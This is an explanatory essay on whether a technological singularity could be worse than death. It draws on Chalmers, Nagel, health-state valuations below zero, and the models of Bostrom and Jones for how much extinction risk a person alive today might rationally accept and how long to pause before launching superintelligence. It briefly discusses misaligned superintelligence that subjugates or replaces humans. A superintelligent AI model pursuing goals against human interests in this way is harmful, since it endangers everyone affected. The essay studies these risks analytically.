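# Could a technological singularity be worse than death? Self-interested and impartial judgements of an intelligence explosion

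## What is being judged, and from whose standpoint

A technological singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, as each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and human extinction among the dangers.

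Whether an intelligence explosion would be good depends on whose interests count. Someone judging it for themselves may ask how it would affect the rest of their own life. A government or a moral philosopher might count everyone alive, everyone who will ever live, or animals and thinking machines as well. These judges can agree on every fact about what would happen and still reach opposite verdicts.

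### The explosion and its timing

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

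Chalmers turned this into an argument with premises about three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each has the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would not want to keep building such systems or would actively prevent it.

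The name "singularity" comes from mathematics and fits best when speed grows along with intelligence. If machines take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the process well before infinity, but Chalmers argues that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

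Philosophers and scientists were divided over the argument. Of the twenty-six responses in a journal symposium, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counted about four that presented a singularity as likely, another eleven or so that were sympathetic to the idea, and about seven that rejected it outright. Later, David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The semiconductor industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips from 1971 to 2014 only by adding more money and people, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Bottlenecks also slow growth. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work and leave the last tenth unchanged, the whole runs at most ten times faster. These are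 good reasons to doubt that growth would continue unchecked, though machines could still far surpass human intelligence before it levelled off.

In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Many people in the industry now talk about it arriving within years. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the coming year's choices would matter greatly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organizations change will determine the pace of AI's effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers flatly rejected the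 research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said the large effects would take "decades, not months or years".

Whether an intelligence explosion comes in years or decades matters more to some judges than to others. A thirty-year delay is short for humanity as a whole, but it can determine whether an eighty-year-old lives to see the event.

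### Good for me, or good that it happens

Chalmers asks how good the world after a singularity would be "for me and for those that I care about", and separately how good it is, from a relatively neutral standpoint, that such a world comes to exist. He calls the first subjective value and the second objective value. Self-interested value and impartial value are plainer names, and they don't suggest that a person's interests are whatever that person thinks they are.

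The self-interested and impartial standpoints agree that ending disease and poverty would be good and that destroying all sentient life would be bad. They can differ on other outcomes. Chalmers calls the subjugation of humans by machines "at least subjectively bad", which leaves open whether it would be bad impartially. Many people would count human immortality as good for those who got it, and Chalmers adds only that it would "perhaps" be good objectively. The wholesale replacement of humans by machines would plausibly be bad for us, but someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could count it as a gain. Great scientific progress might be objectively good even if the people living through it were miserable because they faced constant competition and instability and their own intellectual work seemed pointless.

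The split also matters for deciding what to build. One possible route to superintelligence is brain emulation, in which engineers copy the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to run it on a computer. Chalmers sees a strong self-interested case for this, because emulated people would probably keep their basic human values and some of us might survive in that form. But if the alternative were to create an objectively better species, Chalmers thinks either choice could be morally better.

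Chalmers's first question is wider than strict self-interest because it includes "those that I care about". The parent of a newborn, for example, has a stake in the year 2100 even if the parent does not expect to live that long. It is clearer to start with one person's own life and then widen the scope in steps.

| Standpoint | Who counts | What the wider circle brings in |
|---|---|---|
| One person | The person judging | That person's age, health and position |
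| All people now alive | Everyone alive today, equally | Other people's ages, health and positions |
| All present and future people | Also people who may or may not come to exist | Every later generation that extinction would prevent |
| All beings that can suffer or flourish | Also animals, and machines if they have minds | Suffering and flourishing outside humanity |

Philosophers have names for two of these steps. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, a slightly larger group than the people now alive. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice.

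### A judge who does not know who they are

One person's standpoint and that of everyone now alive are closer than they look. Imagine a judge who knows nothing about themselves: no age, no medical history, no country, no bank balance. The judge could be any one of the N people now alive, with the same chance of being each. If some option gives person 1 a life worth v₁, person 2 a life worth v₂, and so on, then the judge's expected value from that option is

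(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

and that is also the average over everyone alive. Since the two figures are the same for every option, a selfish judge who is ignorant in this way ranks the options exactly as someone would who cared about the average. The result rests on two assumptions: that lives are comparable in worth from one person to another, and that the judge goes by expected value alone. A judge with a special dread of the worst case would depart from the plain average.

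An example with invented numbers shows how a judge's decision can change once they learn their own position. Half of a population has 40 good years left and the other half has 10. A gamble has a one in five chance of killing everyone at once and a four in five chance of adding five years to every life. If they take it, the young can expect 0.8 × 45 = 36 years, down from 40, and the old can expect 0.8 × 15 = 12 years, up from 10. A judge who does not know which group they belong to can expect 24 years, down from 25, and so refuses the gamble. The same judge would accept it after learning that they are old.

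Whenever a person's self-interest conflicts with the average good of people now alive, some fact about that person explains the difference. Age is the obvious one, but health and wealth can have the same effect. Nick Bostrom's 2026 model weighs the gamble for people now alive, and what is best for them on average can be a bad gamble for a healthy twenty-year-old.

Whoever makes the judgement already exists, so uncertainty about their own position gives them no selfish reason to count people who may never be born. A disaster that is certain to kill a random fifth of humanity and one that has a one-in-five chance of killing everybody expose each living person to the same risk of death. Someone who counts future people will find the second far worse, because it could cause human extinction.

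### What is bad about death

Comparing a singularity with death requires some account of what is wrong with dying. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) asks whether it is bad to die if death is the permanent end of a person's existence. His answer, now known as the deprivation account, is that death is bad only because life is good and death takes away the life that the person would otherwise have had. Nagel argues that people who fear death do not fear unconsciousness itself, since they do not usually mind being unconscious as long as it does not take up too much of their waking life.

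Epicurus denied that death is bad for the one who dies, because he held that all good and evil lie in sensation and death is the absence of sensation. If death removes the person, nobody seems to be left to suffer the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the most influential case against the thesis that death can harm the one who dies. The encyclopedia also raises two difficulties for the deprivation account: when the harm takes place, and why death should harm us when plenty of other things deprive us of goods without harming us.

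Most people side with Nagel in practice, but they may not notice that the deprivation account implies that a fate worse than death is possible. As Matthew McClure puts it, dying is *sometimes* bad for us, because it only sometimes keeps us from well-being that we would otherwise have had. On this account, a death is as bad as the life it cuts off would have been good. If that life would have contained more bad than good, death benefits the person, and living on would have been worse than dying.

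An Epicurean believes that death does not harm the person who dies. On this view, escaping death from old age, a large part of what a singularity might offer, is not worth much, and the risk of sudden extinction is nothing to fear. Pain still counts in full because people feel it. The Epicurean therefore compares the quality of lives actually lived, and a chance of prolonged torment weighs more heavily in that comparison than it does for someone who also counts centuries of extra life as a benefit.

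### Weights below zero

Doctors face this question in practice. In a standard medical ethics textbook quoted in Fiester's *Surrogate Wars*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that suffering and loss of mental capacity can become so severe that death is in a patient's best interests. Fiester calls a life "value-negative existence" when the pain and suffering ahead outweigh any possible benefit. On the deprivation account, though, only suffering can make a life worse than death. Someone who has permanently lost all awareness has nothing more to lose by dying and nothing to gain, so their state is about level with death.

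Health economists put numbers on such judgements. They multiply the years spent in a state of health by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative for states worse than death. Many use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of these five dimensions has five levels of severity, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health.

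The weights come from interviews in which people trade length of life against quality. A person who values ten years in some state as much as six years in full health gives that state a weight of 0.6. If the state seems worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. A person who values those twenty years only as much as four healthy years gives the state a weight of (4 − 10) / 10 = −0.6. A person who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones gives it −1, the lowest weight the method allows.

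For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 British adults in this way, and each adult valued ten states. The worst state on the questionnaire was valued at −0.567, close to the −0.594 from an earlier version in the 1990s. A year in that state cancels a little over half a year of full health. NICE, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to Britain's National Health Service, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body.

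There is much less agreement on how many states fall below zero. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found that 5.1% of states did so in its weights for England, compared with more than a third in the older set. People do judge some states to be worse than death, but how many depends partly on how the question is framed. In the experiment described in *Does context matter?*, British respondents put 12.2% of states below death when given no background story, and 24.6% when asked to imagine palliative care with three months to live and limited support. The share also rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland.

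In one survey, most seriously ill patients rated some conditions as no better than death. Between July 2015 and March 2016, the physician Emily Rubin and two colleagues asked 180 inpatients at a Philadelphia hospital to rate a list of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". The patients were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2% gave those ratings to needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% to needing round-the-clock care. More than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

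In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, from CHIBE, a health-economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin warns against taking the answers literally and notes that most of these patients were not living with the conditions they rated. People asked about a single impairment tend to focus on it and forget the rest of life, and they are poor at predicting how far they would adapt. Some of those who rated incontinence as worse than death would very likely change their minds if they became incontinent. This is a reason to distrust the percentages, and also to be careful with anyone's confident verdict, in either direction, on life after a singularity, which nobody has experienced.

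All of these numbers concern ordinary illness, which usually ends in recovery or death. None of the 3,125 states describes deliberate torment or misery that lasts for centuries, and because the method allows no value below −1, it could not distinguish either from a very bad year in hospital. The weights show that the scale continues below zero but give little idea of how far.

### A bad outcome and a bad gamble

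A person who calls the singularity "worse than death" may mean that some of its possible outcomes are worse than death (the bad-outcome claim), or that the whole prospect is worse than dying when all outcomes, including the good ones, are weighted by their probability (the bad-gamble claim). People can easily confuse the two, because vividly picturing the worst outcome tends to make them overlook the others.

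Another example with invented numbers shows that the bad-outcome claim can be true even when the gamble as a whole is better than death. Suppose a singularity offers a person a 90% chance of 50 good years and a 10% chance of 20 years at a weight of −0.5. The bad branch is worth −10, so the bad-outcome claim is true, but the whole gamble is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44 good years, which is much better than dying. If the bad branch instead lasts 1,000 years at the same weight, it is worth −500 and the gamble is worth 45 − 50 = −5, so the person would do better to die today. The probabilities and the misery of each bad year are the same in both cases, and only the length of the bad branch differs.

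Someone who turns down the gamble, however, normally lives out an ordinary life rather than dying today. Suppose they have 40 good years left. If the bad branch lasts 200 years, it is worth −100 and the gamble is worth 45 − 10 = 35, which is better than death but worse than declining the gamble. This person has a sound selfish reason to oppose the singularity but would be wrong to call the gamble worse than death.

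## The case that a singularity is a gamble worth taking for a person alive today

The fullest argument that a singularity is worth the risk starts from the fact that everyone alive today will die anyway. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison some critics make between AI development and Russian roulette, because a roulette player would be safe if they put the gun down, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day from causes other than AI.

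His patient has severe heart disease. Without an operation they can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery could kill them on the operating table, but if it works they get many more years in better health. They might do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, provided the disease does not kill them first. The comparison suits a single person's prospects, but a heart patient risks only their own life, while launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who never agreed to it.

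Bostrom counts only existing people and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Replying to critics under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, he had already argued that this person-affecting perspective "favors speed", because people now alive may die within the century and advanced technology might save them.

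### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 more years to live, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Remaining life expectancy at a constant yearly risk is one divided by that risk, so each person could then expect to live about 1,400 more years (1/0.0007).

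If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of failure x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the right-hand side would stay at 40 but the prize would be 60, and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general rule also allows for better or worse lives. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality weights of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better if

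x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom's results for six cases are below. Each percentage is the highest risk of immediate death at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Both quality weights must be positive, and failure counts as zero because it means instant death, so the formula cannot represent a fate worse than death. This matters most where Bostrom argues that the tolerable chance of a *misaligned* superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might be higher still, "plausibly as high as 100%", because such a system might not kill everyone. That possibility favours launching only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

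Readers focused on the 97% figure, and Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable, although the paper's own table is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". He meant only that, under the paper's assumptions, taking the gamble raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Life expectancy is an average, and a person who took the gamble at 96% would almost certainly die the same day. Bostrom's later models partly address the separate question of whether anyone should want to maximize that average.

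### How long to wait

Real decision-makers can also launch later, after more work on safety. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year. If that fraction is g, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Life expectancy for a launch at time t is then

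E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the life a person can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

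If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that it is 18% after one year, then p₀ = 0.2, r = 0.105, m₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 and m₁ = 1/1,400 = 0.0007. The expression in brackets comes to 1.074, its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by r gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Another year of safety work would cut it by about two percentage points, but an average person would have about a two-point chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The two cancel out, so waiting longer gains nothing.

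Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. It is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because the safety work is soon done, and zero if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, because waiting achieves almost nothing. The best wait is long when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years, and the 14.3 printed in the paper is a misprint.

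The precise waiting times matter less than they seem to. In the case with a 20% starting risk, life expectancy, E(t), is about 1,120 years for an immediate launch and less than one year higher for a launch after eight months. The same formula gives 1,094 years for a launch after five years. A person who insisted on five years of safety work would give up a little over 2% of their life expectancy and face a risk of 11.8% at launch. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, self-interest gives only a weak reason to prefer eight months to five years, and a modest concern for anything else could outweigh it.

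### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year today. After discounting, the 1,400 years of the long life are worth about 33 years and the ordinary life about 18. The long life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, rather than 35 times as much.

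Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which can reverse the effect of discounting. An impatient person who expects only a longer life prefers to wait, but one who expects a much better life does not want to delay the launch.

Finally, Bostrom adds risk aversion with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the discounted, quality-adjusted amount of life and γ measures how quickly extra life loses value. His main figure, γ = 0.26, comes from health economics research. Without discounting, it makes 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as 40.

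The table adds these changes one at a time. The waiting times are Bostrom's. He does not publish the launch-or-never limits below the first row, so those come from applying his formulas to his assumptions.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 80% and falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
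| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Also, life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Also, risk aversion of 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes shift the answer but do not reverse it. That is fair for the middle columns, but discounting alone cuts the now-or-never limit by more than half. For people alive today, waiting 75.8 years is also almost the same as refusing the gamble, since someone with a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death has only a 15% chance of surviving that long.

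The choice of γ deserves more suspicion than it gets. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and that some would refuse even if they were also offered $10,000. A person with γ = 0.26 also refuses the coin flip, but accepts once the chance of success reaches 60%, which still seems reckless. Someone who would need a 90% chance of success to take the same bet has a γ of about 0.85. Without discounting or any gain in quality of life, the highest risk this person should take for 1,400 years is 42%. With the 3% discount rate and life twice as good, it is about 18%, compared with 61% in the table.

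Bostrom's range for γ, 0.15 to 0.35, has evidence behind it, and the 90% person is only an illustration. But the health economists he draws on study ordinary human lives, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value living for centuries. A cautious person could accept everything else in the model and still turn down a one-in-four risk.

### Move fast, then pause

The argument so far treats superintelligence as something people could switch on today. Bostrom's more elaborate model has two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the second, a developer has such a system and can pause before deploying it widely.

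He expects safety work to go fastest just after the second phase begins, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. At these rates, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk almost in half.

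The best pause is usually short. If AGI were available now, the best pause would be zero at a 1% risk, 3.6 months at 5%, 1.3 years at 20%, and 6.3 years at 80%. If AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause at the end of those ten years is only 1.3 years, even with a starting risk of 99%.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the first phase as well. If AGI is ten years off by default and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to bring it forward by the full ten years and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By his figures, the risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with about 16% if the person kept to the original schedule and paused for just as long. The person accepts about ten extra percentage points of risk to avoid ten years of ordinary mortality.

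Testing can improve the plan. In one version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and a test fails with a probability equal to the system's true risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four tests out of five, so one pass proves little, but a run of failures is a strong warning. In a scenario where AGI arrives after five years, testing moves the average launch from 1.5 to 3.0 years after AGI and cuts the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk. The best plan is to let the launch date depend on the results, which requires someone willing to stop when the results are bad.

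The weakest part of this plan is that racing to AGI may make the pause impossible. The case for hurrying depends on a burst of safety progress at the end, and on developers using it. Bostrom's rates of safety progress are illustrative, and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. By his account, the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and a company that pauses alone can do so only until a competitor catches up. Many of the pauses he calculates are longer than that. A person who expects no pause should be much less keen to hurry.

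He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Wealth and years of life

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a much more cautious answer by looking first at wealth. In his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The figures here come from that paper, not the version a journal published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

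In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year society uses it. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones, like Bostrom, measures with a coefficient γ. The two numbers are not comparable, because Jones's γ applies to what a person consumes and Bostrom's to how much life they get.

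With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. It is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. With γ = 3, it is best to stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%. These results assume a yearly extinction risk of 1%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to run the AI at all for any of the three values of γ.

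Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, as Bostrom's does. It also includes a singularity in the economist's sense, in which consumption becomes infinite. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Aversion to risk over consumption (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
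| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth adds little well-being in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Jones sets his scale by the value Americans put on a year of life, about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. With γ = 2, a year of life today scores 6 on that scale and a year of infinite consumption scores 7. A person who can already buy most of what they want would be foolish to risk their life for an improvement of one-sixth.

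This ceiling does not apply to longer life. In the model, halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and the acceptable risk of extinction to between a quarter and a third, even for people who care little about extra wealth. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying.

Jones's results therefore partly support and partly undermine Bostrom's argument. If Bostrom's two death rates replace Jones's in the formula for a singularity with γ = 2, the limit rises from 30% to about 72%. So most of the gap between their limits comes from how much longer they expect people to live. But if γ is 2 or more, wealth alone cannot justify Bostrom's assumption that life could become two or ten times as good. The improvement has to come from better health, or from pleasures and abilities that money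 cannot buy today.

Jones's calculation adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so it is not purely selfish. But it treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, as a self-interested person would. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept higher risks.

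### Whether the long lives would come, and how soon

A death rate that stays at a 20-year-old's level for centuries means that people stop ageing. Bostrom imagines medicine that regrows the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease and removes every tumour cell without side effects. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, which reports a November 2026 interview, points out that he has no clinical evidence that any of this is achievable. Bostrom told the interviewer that a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years was "a quite conservative lower bound". He reasoned that most deaths among healthy young adults have external causes, and that a superintelligence could reduce accidents, infections and suicides too.

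Some readers objected that the figure was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate how life expectancy can rise even at a high risk. He added that the later models do not depend on it in the same way. He is right, because with a 3% discount rate, replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the launch-or-never limit only from 44% to 45%.

Whether and when the treatments arrive matters much more. Suppose a launch that does not kill everyone has only a 10% chance of producing 1,400-year lives, and otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they would have had. A person who counts all years equally should still accept a risk of death of up to 77%, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years in expectation. At a 3% discount rate, the limit is 7%.

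Delay has a similar effect. In Bostrom's formulas, the death rate falls on the day of the launch. But he also argues that AI just short of AGI would not reduce deaths quickly, because many treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach patients worldwide. A superintelligence could design better drugs and perhaps predict the results of many trials, but some of those obstacles would remain, especially if human institutions set the pace of change, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect. If the cures arrive 20 years after a successful launch, and people die at today's rate until then, the undiscounted limit drops only from 97% to 95%, but the discounted limit drops from 44% to 21%.

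These four limits are new calculations that use Bostrom's death rates and assume no change in the quality of life. They show how much his case depends on a person's attitude to their own distant future. Someone who values their four-hundredth year as much as the next one can be deeply sceptical about rejuvenation and still find the gamble attractive, but someone with ordinary impatience has to believe that the cures are likely and will come soon. There is a respectable argument that such impatience is irrational, since a year of life is no worse for coming late, though anyone who accepts it has to be willing to risk their next 40 years on it.

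### Cryonics and longevity medicine

Superintelligence is a bad idea if people could live for centuries without it, just as surgery is a bad idea if a pill would work as well. Several readers complained that Bostrom had not estimated how likely people are to live that long without superintelligence.

The launch-or-never rule can be adjusted to account for their complaint. Suppose a person who forgoes superintelligence has some chance of living 1,400 years by other means, and otherwise gets 40 years. That chance makes forgoing superintelligence more valuable, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 87% if the chance is 10%, and to 49% if it is 50%. Each ten-point increase in the chance lowers the acceptable risk by almost ten points.

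One candidate is cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. One commenter noted that Bostrom's reasoning works just as well for cryonics: a small chance of a very long life is worth a lot to someone who would otherwise certainly die, and a failed preservation kills nobody else. People with cryonics would also lose less by waiting for superintelligence, because dying in the meantime might not be final. In the earlier case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about seven years if half of those who die before a successful launch could be revived afterwards.

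Bostrom replied that there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, and had done so for decades. He saw the main obstacles as social, since hardly anyone signs up and the prospect of a long separation from everyone they know puts people off. These obstacles are a good reason not to expect cryonics to save most people now alive, but a much weaker objection for someone thinking about their own survival, who can sign up whatever everyone else does.

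Longevity medicine would be easier to accept, but Bostrom says that technical progress so far has been slow. He adds that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and lose only as much as they would by waiting less than ten years today.

His two-phase model shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If AGI is available now with a risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the death rate has already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause is 6.3 years, or 14.9 years for someone who discounts the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. Such a breakthrough is worth more when the risk is higher. At a risk of 80%, the best pause after the breakthrough is 33.8 years at the lower discount rate.

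Bostrom hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this kind of medicine, which he takes as another reason to pause late rather than early. He also points out that, besides ageing, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a collapse of public order could kill people while they wait. If people could become safe from ageing and these other dangers, both individually and collectively, he thinks that even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI. The case for hurrying therefore depends on both the promise of superintelligence and the judgement that nothing else will keep today's people alive long enough. Bostrom does not estimate how likely that is.

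### Whether a very long life is worth having

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless human life would be unbearable. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" is named after Elina Makropulos, from a play by Karel Čapek. She is 342 years old, and an elixir has kept her at 42 for three centuries. Everything that could mean something to a woman of her character has already happened. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

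Williams thought that death is bad for us because it frustrates our categorical desires, the ones that give us a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to raise a child or finish a book. But he also thought that a person with a fixed character would eventually run out of these desires. If the person's character kept changing so that new desires replaced the old, it would be unclear why they should look forward to that distant life as their own, since it might have nothing to do with anything they care about now.

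John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures do not wear out. Climbing a mountain once may be enough, but people keep going back to good food, music and friendship. A life with enough variety might never become dull, though nobody has lived long enough to find out.

Williams's argument is less damaging to the case for superintelligence than it first appears, though. The life Bostrom describes is long but not endless, and people who could keep themselves young could presumably also stop, as Makropulos did. Boredom would make a long life worse than death only for someone who could not end it, although it would still reduce the benefit of a successful launch. If a person expected to tire of life and end it after 300 more years, their life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 270 years, because an accident might kill them earlier. The launch-or-never limit would then be 85%,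 still without discounting.

Williams's point about changing character is a stronger objection. If the person who exists in 500 years has none of my memories, projects or attachments, I have little selfish reason to risk my life for them. This gives an impatient person a better reason than impatience to discount distant years, since those years belong less and less to them.

Another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", sets the limit much lower. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 does a person little further good because they have already had a full life. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best launch date significantly later. Most of the extra years would lose their value, although a better quality of life would still count for something, and young people would have more to fear from an early launch because it might kill them before they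 reach 70.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses being old with being ill, lonely and short of prospects. Those conditions make extra years less attractive today, but a successful superintelligence is supposed to remove them. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and survivors were even less willing to trade time away a year later. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. The study is strong evidence that life does not lose its value at 70, but much weaker evidence about the value of a five-hundredth year.

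The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models maximize. He does not think an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and he expects most people to find the offer absurd. Bostrom allows for such answers, since people may disagree with him about the facts, care about their grandchildren or humanity's future, or misjudge their own interests. Häggström regards the last explanation as paternalism, and finds it especially objectionable when the gamble carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

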